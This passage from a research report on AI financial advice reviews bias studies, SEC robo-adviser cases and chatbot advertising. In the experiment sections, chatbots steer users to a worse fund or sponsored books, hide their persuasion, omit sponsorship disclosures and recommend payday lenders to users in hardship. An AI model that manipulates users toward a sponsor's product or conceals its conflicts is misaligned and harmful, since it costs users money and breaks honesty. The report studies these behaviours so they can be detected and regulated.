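The same study also changed the race or gender of the person in the prompt. One scenario involved a 30-year-old with $300,000 to invest and a low risk tolerance. Quartz reports that DeepSeek recommended 75% in bonds for an African American man and 30% for a white man or woman, a difference of $135,000 between otherwise identical people. ChatGPT, Copilot and DeepSeek also recommended larger emergency funds for women and African Americans, while some of the other tools made no distinction.

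These results are hard to interpret because a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt. As Cude, Nicolini and Chatterjee (2026) describe the study, the researchers gave each tool the same prompt and then changed the race or gender. Unless they repeated every version many times, they can't tell a consistent bias from an unusual answer. Reports of the study also disagree on some details. Peat writes that all seven chatbots recommended that everybody withdraw 4% a year in retirement, while Quartz reports that two of them suggested 5% for some groups.

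The Bond University study is stronger on this point, since it asked about each of 1,000 clients five times. It found smaller effects:

- ChatGPT's advice showed no detectable effect of gender or ethnicity, though the test could have missed small ones.
- Claude's odds of recommending a riskier portfolio were 44% higher for women than for identical men.
- Gemini's odds of recommending a riskier portfolio were about a third lower for Black, Hispanic and Asian clients than for identical white clients.

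The researchers illustrated this with a client on the borderline between two portfolios, where such effects are easiest to see. Gemini had a 37% chance of recommending the riskiest portfolio if the client was white and a 27% to 29% chance if he wasn't. Most clients were not borderline and would have received the same portfolio whatever their ethnicity. Gemini's ethnicity effect is also only just statistically significant.

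Removing personal details from the prompt may not make the advice neutral. In *AI and Perception Biases in Investments*, Fedyk, Kakhbod and colleagues compared how 1,272 people and 1,350 AI-generated respondents rated stocks, bonds and cash. By default, the AI's ratings were closest to those of young people with high incomes. This skew disappeared when the prompt included demographic details. A 60-year-old on a low income who leaves those details out could therefore get advice better suited to a young person with a high income.

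Models also make assumptions from the details they do get. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, had three older models play different investors and fill in a questionnaire from the US broker Charles Schwab. GPT-4o's average risk score was 13 when it played someone with below-average wealth and 30 when it played someone with above-average wealth. Having less money can reduce a person's risk capacity, but it doesn't show how they feel about risk, and Schwab's questions were mostly about attitudes and experience. The study tested how models play investors, not how they advise them, but a chatbot that filled in a client's missing answers this way would be guessing at preferences the client could have stated.

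### When to override the client

The warning about unreliable answers had a side effect that shows why this is difficult. For clients who had said they would take no financial risk, the models recommended an average of 4% in stocks without the warning and 22% with it. A client with $100,000 would have $18,000 more in stocks and would lose another $5,400 if stocks fell 30%.

The models' advice corrected a mistake if the client had ticked the wrong box, but it went against the client's only request if they meant their answer. Bakshi and colleagues point out that a single answer can't show which was the case, and they argue that clients should be the ones to state how willing they are to take risk.

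Merton's formula gives a rough comparison of the harm from holding too much and too little in stocks. With a 5% excess return and 18% volatility, a client who should hold 4% in stocks but holds 22% is about as badly off as if they lost 2% a year for certain. A client who should hold 22% but holds 4% is as badly off as if they lost about 0.4% a year. So when an adviser can't find out more, it is safer to accept a cautious client's stated preference.

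But an ideal share of 4% implies a risk aversion of almost 40, far above the values of 3 to 10 that researchers usually use. Some of these clients may think that an index fund is as risky as a single company's shares, or that losses in a crash are always permanent. Raising their stock share without telling them would not correct this misunderstanding, but an adviser could explain how diversified funds have performed over periods as long as the client plans to invest, and then ask again. A client who still wants no stocks has made an informed choice, even if it is expensive.

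The case for stepping in is stronger when a client wants more risk than their finances can bear. Someone who needs a $40,000 house deposit next spring and puts it all in stocks would have $28,000 left after a 30% fall. An adviser can object based on the goal and date the client supplied, without guessing at the client's real preferences. The adviser should still ask before refusing, because the client may have other savings or be happy to buy later. The legal duty may be stricter, depending on whether the law treats the service as an adviser.

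Adjusting advice because of a client's race is much harder to defend. Swarn Chatterjee, one of the University of Georgia researchers, suggested that a chatbot might recommend a larger emergency fund to a minority man on the assumption that he would take longer to find a new job. That may be true on average, but this client could have a very secure job. If job security matters to the advice, the chatbot should ask every client about it.

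## Experiments on biased chatbots and the people who follow them

The bad advice in the previous section was accidental. A chatbot can also give bad advice because the company that runs it earns more from one product than another and has instructed it to favor that product. To test whether customers can resist such advice, researchers need a choice with a right answer that does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees, so that one left the investor with less money whatever the market did.

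### A fee comparison that looks like a trade-off

Suppose two funds hold the same shares. Fund A charges $1 on every purchase and 2% of the balance at the end. Fund B charges $2 on every purchase and 1% of the balance at the end. If someone invests $50 at a time, $49 of each purchase goes into shares in A and $48 in B. If prices don't move, A pays back 98% of $49 ($48.02) and B pays back 99% of $48 ($47.52).

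| Amount per purchase | Paid back by fund A | Paid back by fund B |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $48.02 | $47.52 |
| $100 | $97.02 | $97.02 |
| $200 | $195.02 | $196.02 |

A is better for purchases below $100 and B for purchases above it. For a purchase of *x*, a purchase fee *b* and a final fee *a*, the investor gets back:

final amount = (*x* − *b*) × (1 − *a*) × market growth

Market growth is the same for both funds, so it cannot change which one leaves an investor with more money. In a long boom, A takes 2% of a much larger balance, but the extra dollar that B takes at the start would have grown too. If prices double, the $50 investor gets $96.04 from A and $95.04 from B.

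The comparison is hard because neither fund is cheaper on both fees, and one fee is in dollars while the other is a percentage. A shortcut is to convert the purchase fee to a percentage and add it to the other fee. At $50 a purchase, A costs 2% + 2% = 4% and B costs 4% + 1% = 5%. This gives the right answer here, but an investor would only think to use it after realising that the size of the purchase matters. An investor who looks only for the lowest percentage fee, a good rule for most index funds, will pick B every time.

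### What people chose

Greubel and colleagues ran their experiment online in April and May 2026. In each of six rounds, investors received 100 units of experimental money, worth 25 pence in real pay. They decided once how much to put into an index fund every round, and the rest went into an account that paid no interest. They saw the fees only after making this decision. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, while fund B charged 6 units and 3%. Fund A was better for purchases of up to 66 units, and fund B for larger ones.

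Some investors chose alone. Others first exchanged messages with an adviser, and the researchers picked at random which fund each adviser would promote. One group talked to a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini and had no stated owner. Another group learned that the same chatbot came from their bank, and that a participant playing the bank would earn a bonus that depended on their choice. A third group talked to another participant, who earned a £2.50 bonus if the investor chose the promoted fund. A smaller group talked to people who said they worked as financial advisers, and these advisers could earn the same bonus. Investors with human advisers also knew about the bonus, but no investor learned its size or which fund triggered it.

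Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The table gives the share who did so with each adviser.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary participant on commission | 80% | 49% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82% | 38% |

The chatbot with no stated owner raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. When the researchers asked the same model to identify the better fund without promoting either, it was right in 99% of 1,000 tests, so errors about the fees don't explain the drop.

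The 64% figure overstates how many people had worked out the answer, because most investors without advice picked B, the fund with the lower percentage fee, whether or not it was better for them. Among those whose purchases were large enough to make B the better fund, 88% chose it. Among those who should have chosen A, only 28% did. The chatbot raised correct choices in this second group to 74%, or 86% when it came from the bank. But when it promoted A to investors who should have chosen B, fewer than half still chose B.

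Misled investors were only slightly less satisfied with the service. They rated the unowned chatbot 3.75 out of 5, while those it had steered to the better fund rated it 4.08.

The researchers ran the groups on different days instead of assigning people to them at random, and the groups differed slightly in background. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the results. The researchers did randomize the direction of the chatbot's advice, so the 53-point gap between its two versions is very strong evidence that the advice influenced people's choices.

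### Why the chatbot outdid the human advisers

Most investors sent only one message, whether their adviser was a human or the chatbot. The chatbot wrote more than the human advisers and mentioned the fees more often, in 91% of conversations compared with 81%, but neither difference explained much of its advantage.

Greubel and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini rate each conversation for persuasiveness from 1 to 9, without telling it who the adviser was. The chatbot averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7. After adjusting for these scores, the chatbot's lead in steering people fell from 12.2 points to 2.2. This suggests the chatbot had the lead because it argued better, but the judge was the same model as the adviser and may have rated its own style higher. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results.

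The comparison with professionals is less clear because only 200 investors talked to one, about 100 for each direction of advice. When both promoted the worse fund, the professionals did almost as much damage as the chatbot, and the difference could easily be chance. The experiment does show that a chatbot can match a commissioned salesperson, and a company can run one for millions of customers at very little cost.

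### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found similar effects when 2,012 US readers chose an e-book from a large catalogue. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would have picked one by chance. The results hardly differed between the five leading models used to run the chatbots.

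The table shows the average detection score. A reader's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How readers shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
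| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless it had been instructed to persuade. The chatbot praised the sponsored book in nearly every conversation, but the best predictor of success was whether it raised doubts about the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two. The researchers did not control which tactics the models used, so this is only a correlation. Still, a chatbot could undersell a cheap index fund in the same way without writing anything untrue, so checking financial advice for false statements could miss it.

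However, being steered to a different novel does little harm. Readers could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. The share who kept it fell by about 5 points once they learned about the sponsorship. A reader may come to enjoy the sponsored book, but the worse fund costs an investor money regardless.

### How readily models favour a sponsor

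In both experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to promote a product. *Ads in AI Chatbots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what 23 models would do when the company only encouraged them to put its sponsors first. It measured what the models wrote and involved no customers.

In the main test, a user asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. Models were more likely to recommend the sponsored flight to users who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

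A test about debt is closer to financial advice. The user had serious money problems, and the company had asked the model to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high rates, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. That condition gave the models an easy reason not to mention the lenders. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended them, but the other nine models tested did so at least 60% of the time.

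Instructions to put the customer first worked for many models, though often only partly. They backfired for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when the prompt told them to act only for the customer. A company therefore can't assume that one sentence in a hidden prompt will protect its users, and has to test the model it runs. Newer models may behave differently.

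Users may be able to protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated these experiments on twelve models and found that when users added a request of about thirty tokens, the preference for sponsors disappeared in all of them, except for harmful products such as the payday loans. For the two funds, a table of fees would not be enough, since it would show the same apparent trade-off. The investor would have to ask how many dollars each fund would pay back on purchases of a given size. No one has tested whether a chatbot instructed to promote one fund would answer that honestly.

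### Choosing an adviser and following one

A biased chatbot can harm investors only if they follow its advice. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (Merkle, 2025) reports three experiments in which 1,176 people, with money at stake, received recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. Yet when people could choose their adviser, most picked the professional. Merkle attributes this to doubts about AI's abilities that last until people see its advice. A stated preference for human advisers is therefore a poor guide to how people will act once they receive a chatbot's advice.

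Yang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in an earlier field experiment. In autumn 2021, they gave 130 customers of a German savings bank €100 to invest in each of ten personal loans, though only a few customers, chosen by lottery, received a real payout. Some customers saw recommendations from an AI system that predicted defaults, and others saw recommendations from a banker who had used the system and had the final word. Customers followed the banker's recommendations 15.5 percentage points more often than the AI's.

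The two AI advisers were very different, though. The bank's system gave a risk rating and a verdict on each loan, and customers couldn't ask it questions. ChatGPT can explain its advice, and by 2025 many people had used it. A human face may add much more to a system that only gives verdicts than to one that can argue fluently for its advice.

The banker didn't make the advice better, since both versions were right about seven of the ten loans. Customers were just as willing to follow the banker's recommendations when they didn't know that AI was involved, so they were probably not responding to the combination of human and machine. Yang and colleagues trace the effect mainly to emotional trust. Customers gained from this trust because the advice was fairly good, and their estimated payoffs rose by 45%. That estimate uses a logarithmic scale, which gives a great deal of weight to investments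 that returned almost nothing. If the advice had been bad, the same trust would have led more people to follow it, so a human in the process is a safeguard only if that person checks the recommendation.

### What carries over to real money

The stakes in the fund experiment were tiny. Participants who invested all 100 units each round and chose the wrong fund lost about 6 pence on average, out of roughly £2.50. For the smallest purchases, the average loss was about 9 pence. Participants could reasonably have accepted the chatbot's advice without checking it. People might check much more carefully before committing their retirement savings.

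On the other hand, real fee differences also look small when people decide, even though the cost builds up over decades. Greubel and colleagues also cite evidence that people buy inferior products with their own money. Studies of Indian insurance agents and US brokers found that sellers on commission steered customers to products strictly worse than available alternatives. The natural experiment at Mezzi showed that changing a chatbot's hidden instructions can shift real purchases too.

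Investors in the experiment made one choice in a single sitting with one adviser. In real life they could ask a second chatbot, and a neutral one would very likely have found the better fund. But experience would not give them a reason to ask, because someone who holds the worse fund sees it rise and fall with the market and never sees what the other would have returned. Merkle found that watching investment results can even mislead people about the quality of the advice by distracting them from the recommendation itself.

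The human advisers were probably weaker than those a bank would employ. Most were ordinary participants who had just learned about the problem, and even the professionals could only chat by text with a stranger. A client who has known an adviser for ten years might trust that person far more, whether or not the advice is good.

The experiment measures what a company could achieve by instructing a chatbot to promote bad funds, not how often chatbots do so today. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini such instructions, and the experiment provides no evidence that ChatGPT promotes bad funds when an ordinary user asks about index funds.

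### Disclosure as a remedy

Disclosure, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, made no detectable difference in the fund experiment. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors who knew about the bank's interest chose correctly, compared with 34.4% of those whose chatbot had no stated owner. The margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, so disclosure might have prevented up to 9 of the 29 points of harm.

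Labeling the sponsored books worked slightly better. It lowered the share of readers who chose one by 5.7 percentage points, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the two groups took part about two weeks apart. Even if the labels caused the whole drop, readers who saw them still chose sponsored books more than twice as often as readers who used the search engine. The labels doubled the detection score, so some readers noticed the promotion and chose a sponsored book anyway.

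The bank's disclosure was also vague. Investors knew that the bank had an interest in their choice but not which fund it preferred. A notice such as "we earn more if you choose fund A, and fund B would leave you with more money" might work much better, but neither experiment tested one. It would also be odd for a company to write that notice instead of simply recommending fund B.

A deeper limitation of disclosure is that it gives people a reason to doubt the advice without telling them which fund is better. If it had led every investor to ignore the chatbot, 64% would have picked the better fund, the share among people choosing alone. That is far more than the 34% among investors whose chatbot promoted the worse fund, but less than the 87% among those whose chatbot promoted the better one.

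In the flight tests, models that brought up a sponsored flight left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the least likely to recommend the expensive flight, but it almost never mentioned the sponsorship. A company that wants customers to see a disclosure should therefore display it on the screen rather than rely on the model to mention it.

The researchers mostly want rules that apply to the advice itself. In a University of Bayreuth (2026) press release, Herweg argues that providers should have to keep AI advice in line with customers' interests and check this through monitoring and audits. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, or having outsiders inspect the hidden instructions. Greubel and colleagues propose that if two products offer the same benefits and one pays less in every outcome, a firm should not recommend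 the worse one unless it records a client-specific reason. They also suggest that unusually low customer satisfaction could trigger a review, but the ratings in their own study differed by only a third of a point, so this would be a weak signal.

The screen would have caught every bad recommendation in the fund experiment, and software could apply it automatically. It would catch far fewer in practice, because it only flags funds that are worse in every outcome. An expensive active fund might beat a cheap index fund in some years, so a company could keep recommending it and pass the screen, even if most clients should expect to end up with less.

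## Enforcement cases and commercial conflicts

The chatbots in those experiments promoted the worse fund because researchers told them to. A real company's most likely reason to do the same would be money, and how much it could gain depends on how it charges.

### How automated advisers earn money

A robo-adviser that charges a percentage of assets earns more when a client's portfolio grows, which suits both sides, but also when the client deposits money that would be better used elsewhere. Suppose a client has $10,000 to spare and owes $10,000 on a credit card at 20% interest. Paying off the card saves $2,000 a year in interest. Investing the money instead might earn $700, leaving the client $1,300 worse off, and would bring the adviser $25 in fees.

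Some advisers also sell their own funds and collect the fees, which rewards them for recommending those funds. This hurts clients only if cheaper or better funds exist. Vanguard's robo-adviser invests mainly in Vanguard funds, but its clients paid lower fund costs after they joined.

Brokers that charge no commission often sell their order flow, which means that trading firms pay them for the right to fill customers' orders. These brokers earn more when customers trade more. If a trading firm pays 0.01% of the value of each order, a client with $20,000 who trades $2,000 a year to rebalance brings the broker 20 cents. An AI agent that sold and replaced the whole portfolio every trading day would bring in about $1,000 a year, and the client would pay for the extra trading through slightly worse prices and more tax.

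A subscription costs the same whatever the client buys, so it gives the company no reason to favor one portfolio over another. But it takes a larger share of small accounts, and it rewards the company for keeping customers who no longer need the service, such as someone who has few questions after buying a target-date fund and leaving it alone.

Companies also pay referral fees to whoever sends them a customer. An adviser who collects such fees has a reason to recommend the companies that pay, even when one that pays nothing sells a better product.

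Cash is the least visible source of income for advisory firms. A firm with its own bank can keep part of each portfolio there, lend the money at a higher rate than it pays the client, and keep the difference. This gives the firm an incentive to hold more of the portfolio in cash than the client needs.

### Schwab and the free portfolio

The largest US case against a robo-adviser concerned the cash in clients' portfolios at Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, which Charles Schwab advertised as having no advisory or hidden fees. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) press release *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients from March 2015 to November 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held. Its own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would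 lower their returns without lowering their risk. Schwab moved the cash to its affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

A hypothetical client has $100,000 in the service, 10% of it in cash. The bank pays her 0.1% on that $10,000, while US Treasury bills, which are just as safe, pay 1.5%. She earns $10 a year, $140 less than the bills would pay. If the bank lends the money at 3.5%, it keeps $340 a year before its own expenses, more than the $250 a rival charging 0.25% would collect on the whole account.

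| Service for a $100,000 account | Fee | Interest lost on cash | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee, 10% in cash | $0 | $140 | $140 |
| No fee, 20% in cash | $0 | $280 | $280 |
| No fee, 10% in cash, when bills pay 5% and the bank pays 0.5% | $0 | $450 | $450 |
| 0.25% fee, no cash | $250 | $0 | $250 |

The service with no fee is the cheapest option in the first row and more expensive than the rival in the next two. A well-informed client could reasonably choose it, but Schwab's clients lacked the information to make the comparison. At a 5% return, even the smallest of these costs, 0.14% a year, would leave this client about $7,000 poorer after 20 years.

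The software worked as its designers intended. If the target is 10% cash and the portfolio grows to $120,000, rebalancing will raise the cash to $12,000, so the bank holds more cash as the client's portfolio grows. Returns would not have revealed the problem either, since Schwab came first in Condor Capital's comparison for 2016, in the middle of this period.

Without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay about $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million penalty, all of it to go to harmed clients. They also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review the service's disclosures and marketing. Six days before the SEC announced the settlement, a federal judge in California dismissed a clients' class action that accused the service of violating its fiduciary duty (ThinkAdvisor, 2022).

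### False promises about tax-loss harvesting

The SEC (2018) brought its first cases against robo-advisers in December 2018, when it charged Wealthfront and a smaller firm, Hedgeable. Wealthfront's white paper on tax-loss harvesting had stated since October 2012 that the company monitored all of a client's Wealthfront accounts to avoid wash sales. According to *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), this was false until mid-May 2016, because the software allowed wash sales when it rebalanced a portfolio or when clients ordered trades themselves. Clients who believed the white paper had no reason to check whether their own trades would cause wash sales.

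At least 31% of the Wealthfront accounts using tax-loss harvesting had wash sales. But these made up about 2.3% of the losses the company harvested from 2014 to 2016, so the average harm was small. On average, a client with $1,000 of harvested losses would have $23 of losses from wash sales, delaying about $5 of tax savings at a 22% tax rate.

The same order describes a referral scheme. From mid-2014 to mid-2015, Wealthfront paid bloggers about $97,000 to bring in new clients, with higher payments for larger initial deposits. The bloggers often placed a link to Wealthfront in or near a favorable post about the company or its competitors. Wealthfront did not make the disclosures the law required, so readers could easily have mistaken paid recommendations for independent ones. The scheme brought in tens of millions of dollars. Wealthfront also reposted praise on Twitter from its own employees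 and investors without disclosing their interest.

Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty and had to send every client a copy of the order. It managed over $11 billion at the time. If it charged a 0.25% annual fee on all of those assets, the penalty equaled about three days of revenue.

#### Betterment's three faults

Betterment's case was larger. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) gives an unusually clear account of how an automated service can go wrong without outsiders noticing.

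Betterment's software originally checked each account for losses every trading day. In January 2016, because of constraints on trading volume, the company split its clients into two groups and checked them on alternate days. It did not analyze how the change would affect clients or tell them about it. Some of its marketing continued to promise daily checks until 2019. Whenever the service traded, clients got an email describing it as working for them "every day".

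The second fault affected clients who combined a Betterment portfolio with one from an outside manager, an option available from September 2017. The two portfolios sometimes contained the same funds, so selling a fund in one and buying it in the other could cause a wash sale. Betterment sensibly programmed the software not to harvest losses where this might happen, but it did not tell clients until January 2019 that adding a second portfolio could reduce their tax savings.

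The third fault was a pair of coding errors that switched harvesting off for about 760 accounts whose owners had switched it on. The table shows the damage from each fault. The averages in the last column are calculated from the SEC's figures.

| Fault | Accounts that lost money | Lost tax benefits | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on alternate days | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | $76 |
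| Undisclosed limits with two portfolios | At least 3,200 | $1 million | About $310 |
| Coding errors | At least 700 | $1.1 million | About $1,570 |

Checking for losses every other day cost each client about $25 a year, which fits the simulations in which daily harvesting did hardly better than monthly harvesting. The coding errors were far worse for the clients they affected. They were also harder to spot, because a service that never harvests losses looks much like one that has found none to harvest.

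Betterment discovered both errors only because customers asked questions. After fixing the first in January 2019, it told clients that they might have missed opportunities in 2018, though it knew the error had lasted nearly three years. It paid some of them about $28,600 for 2018 and nothing for the earlier years. It did not tell the other clients affected by the second error because it wrongly concluded that nobody had lost money.

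In July 2018, Betterment also added a clause to its contract that denied liability for losses it failed to harvest. It did not notify existing clients, because the contract made them responsible for checking the website for changes.

Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty to be distributed to affected clients, more than twice what they had lost. According to PLANADVISER, the company said the problem involved less than 1% of the losses it had harvested since 2014 and that the median payout would be under $100. Both figures could be consistent with several hundred clients losing over $1,000 each.

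Neither company profited directly from the missed tax savings, so these cases are mainly about carelessness rather than conflicts of interest. The SEC did not have to show that anyone meant to mislead clients, since negligence is enough under the law it applied. At Betterment, the engineers who changed the software and the compliance staff who reviewed its disclosures had no reliable way to keep each other informed until 2021. A 2017 policy required compliance staff to check whether software changes made the disclosures out of date, but the false statements about daily checks lasted almost two more years.

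### Advisers that claimed to use AI

In March 2024, the SEC settled cases against two small advisers that had advertised AI they did not have. Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024) calls them the regulator's first explicitly AI-related actions against investment advisers. According to the SEC (2024), Delphia, a Toronto firm, claimed from 2019 to 2023 that it used its clients' data to train AI that could predict which companies and trends were "about to make it big", but it had no such technology. Global Predictions, based in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" in 2023 and advertised AI-driven forecasts. According to Davis Polk (2024), the SEC alleged that neither firm had developed the promised algorithm or used one to give advice.

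Global Predictions also falsely claimed to offer tax-loss harvesting, so a client who joined for the tax savings would have received none. Betterment provided the feature, though it worked imperfectly. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not estimate client losses in its announcement.

### How much enforcement records can prove

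These cases provide details that no study of returns could. The SEC established when Betterment's software changed, which accounts the change affected and roughly how much tax their owners failed to save. These findings depended on good records, but until October 2017 Betterment did not accurately record which clients had turned on tax-loss harvesting.

The cases can't show how common misconduct is. According to the SEC (2023), one of its examinations led to the Betterment investigation. Without that examination, the false claims might never have been discovered. If a regulator examined 10 of 100 firms and found misconduct at 2, the true number among all 100 could be anywhere from 2 to 92. An estimate of 20 would make sense only if the regulator had picked the 10 at random, and examiners usually have reasons for choosing a firm.

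The cases also mostly concern what firms told their clients, so a firm that sells a mediocre portfolio and describes it accurately is unlikely to appear in enforcement records, although its clients may lose more than Wealthfront's did. The conduct in all five cases took place between 2012 and 2023, before ChatGPT could read a user's investment accounts.

### Conflicts among human advisers

Human advisers have conflicts of interest too. The Indian insurance agents and US brokers described in the previous section sold inferior products to earn commissions.

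Reuter and Schoar review this research in *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* (2024) and argue that it has focused too much on conflicts of interest. The cost of providing advice and advisers' mistaken beliefs can do just as much damage. An adviser who believes that an expensive fund will beat the market costs the client as much as one who recommends it for the commission, and disclosing commissions would not change the first adviser's recommendation.

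Reuter and Schoar also point out that conflicted advice can be better than none. Suppose an adviser on commission moves a saver's $20,000 from an account that pays no interest into a fund that is expected to earn 5% before costs and charges 1.5%. The saver can expect $700 a year. A similar fund charging 0.1% would bring $980, so the conflict costs the saver $280 a year, but without the adviser the saver would have earned nothing. The same could be true of someone who left a savings account for Schwab's robo-adviser. According to Reuter and Schoar, people with little financial knowledge are more likely to benefit from advice, possibly including conflicted advice, but they are also the least likely to detect misconduct.

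Like a chatbot's mistake, a conflict built into a model portfolio affects every client who has that portfolio. It is also easier to correct, since one change to the software fixes it for everybody. Reuter and Schoar warn that firms can embed conflicts in algorithms that neither households nor regulators can see into. In Schwab's case, the regulator eventually uncovered the conflict, but it had lasted more than three and a half years.

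### What chatbot companies earn money from

OpenAI sells subscriptions, access to its models and advertising. In a November 2025 deal, Intuit, which owns the tax software TurboTax and the credit comparison service Credit Karma, committed more than $100 million to expand its use of OpenAI's models (OpenAI, 2025). The partnership also brought Intuit's apps into ChatGPT.

Intuit says ChatGPT users in the US can now shop for credit cards and loans in the Credit Karma app, and can use TurboTax to estimate their tax refund and book a session with a tax expert. Customer Experience Dive reports that Intuit's executives told investors the partnership was partly meant to introduce people to the company's products.

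Credit Karma earns most of its money from lenders, who pay when a member takes out one of their products. It therefore has a reason to favor cards from issuers that pay well, even if the best card for a particular user comes from a credit union that pays nothing. Neither company said in its announcement whether OpenAI is paid when a user applies for a card or books a tax expert. Even if it isn't, OpenAI has a reason to keep a $100 million customer happy.

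#### Advertising next to financial answers

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Only users on the Free and Go plans see them, and these users began to get access to Finances in October. When the tests started, OpenAI said that ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics. In April it stopped blocking them by default near financial advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). The original announcement still contained the old promise in August, though OpenAI had updated it three times.

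OpenAI's current *Ad policies* (2026) let US companies approved case by case advertise brokerages, financial planning, mortgages, credit cards and personal loans, among other products. OpenAI bans ads for debt settlement, credit repair and alternative investments such as gold bars, and it does not place ads in conversations that reveal serious financial hardship. Someone who asks how to invest their first $5,000 could therefore see an ad for a broker below the answer, while someone about to lose their home should not see one for a loan. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on the software recognizing hardship that a user may only hint at.

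It is unclear how often financial questions lead to ads. Search Engine Journal reports that SE Ranking, which sells ad tracking, found ads on 26% of about 50,000 commercial prompts in July, but the prompts covered 20 subject areas. Financial firms have been hesitant. One agency executive told Marketing Brew that they were "curious with a big dose of caution."

OpenAI states on its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* that ads do not influence answers, run on separate systems and carry clear labels. A language model does read the conversation to nominate suitable ads, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). If ads and answers are separate in the way OpenAI describes, that rules out the most harmful conflict, in which a broker pays to have ChatGPT recommend it. But users can't check this themselves. Wealthfront made an equally plain claim about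 wash sales in an official white paper, and that claim was false for more than three and a half years. The Wealthfront case is a good reason for outsiders to test such claims, though it is not evidence against OpenAI.

OpenAI is less clear about whether account data can be used to choose ads. Advertisers never see a user's chats, but when ad personalization is on, ChatGPT's personalized replies, past chats and memories can help select ads. The help page does not mention linked bank or brokerage accounts. It leaves open whether the ad system can use a reply in Finances that tells a user they have $30,000 in a checking account, which would be very useful for choosing an ad.

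In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, business-sponsored chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an ad (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). OpenAI's promise of independent answers covers ChatGPT's own replies, but a sponsored agent serves the business behind it. If a broker sponsored one, its users would be in much the same position as the people in the fund experiment who knew that the chatbot came from their bank. Most of those people still followed its bad advice.

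## What users believe and which rules protect them

An investor who follows bad advice from a sponsored agent may find that nobody has to compensate them. Surveys suggest this would surprise many users.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates investment firms and advisers, used an online panel to survey 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 on July 24, 2026. All of them owned investments or would consider buying some in the next 12 months. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports these results:

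- 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated.
- 38% believed it was fine to base an investment decision solely on what an AI tool produced.
- 32% wrongly expected compensation through the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints against financial firms, or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme (FSCS), which pays customers of firms that have failed.
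- 73% knew that AI can provide inaccurate information.
- 86% understood that they needed to check the sources an AI tool gives.

The 38% figure measures what people find acceptable, which may differ from what they would do with their own savings. Because the 38% and the 73% add up to more than 100%, at least 11% of the sample must have known that AI can be wrong and still thought it fine to rely on AI alone.

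The 44% figure would have a margin of error of about 4 points if the panel were a random sample, but online panels are not random samples. The survey also left out everyone over 40, and older people usually have more money to lose.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA's board on how AI could change retail finance by 2030, describes a second survey, which covered adults of all ages. Yonder Consulting interviewed 5,026 UK bank customers online in April 2026 and asked what would happen if something went wrong after they used a general-purpose AI service for financial advice. Only 40% knew that they would have no formal way to seek redress. The rest either didn't know or believed that some protection existed. Yet 67% were concerned about a lack of protection if AI in financial services went wrong, so many people worry about protection in general without knowing that they would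 have no formal redress when using these services.

People who expect compensation have less reason to check a chatbot's answer or pay for regulated advice. Neither survey tested whether they take more risks.

### How many people use AI for money decisions

Estimates of use differ enormously, even within one country.

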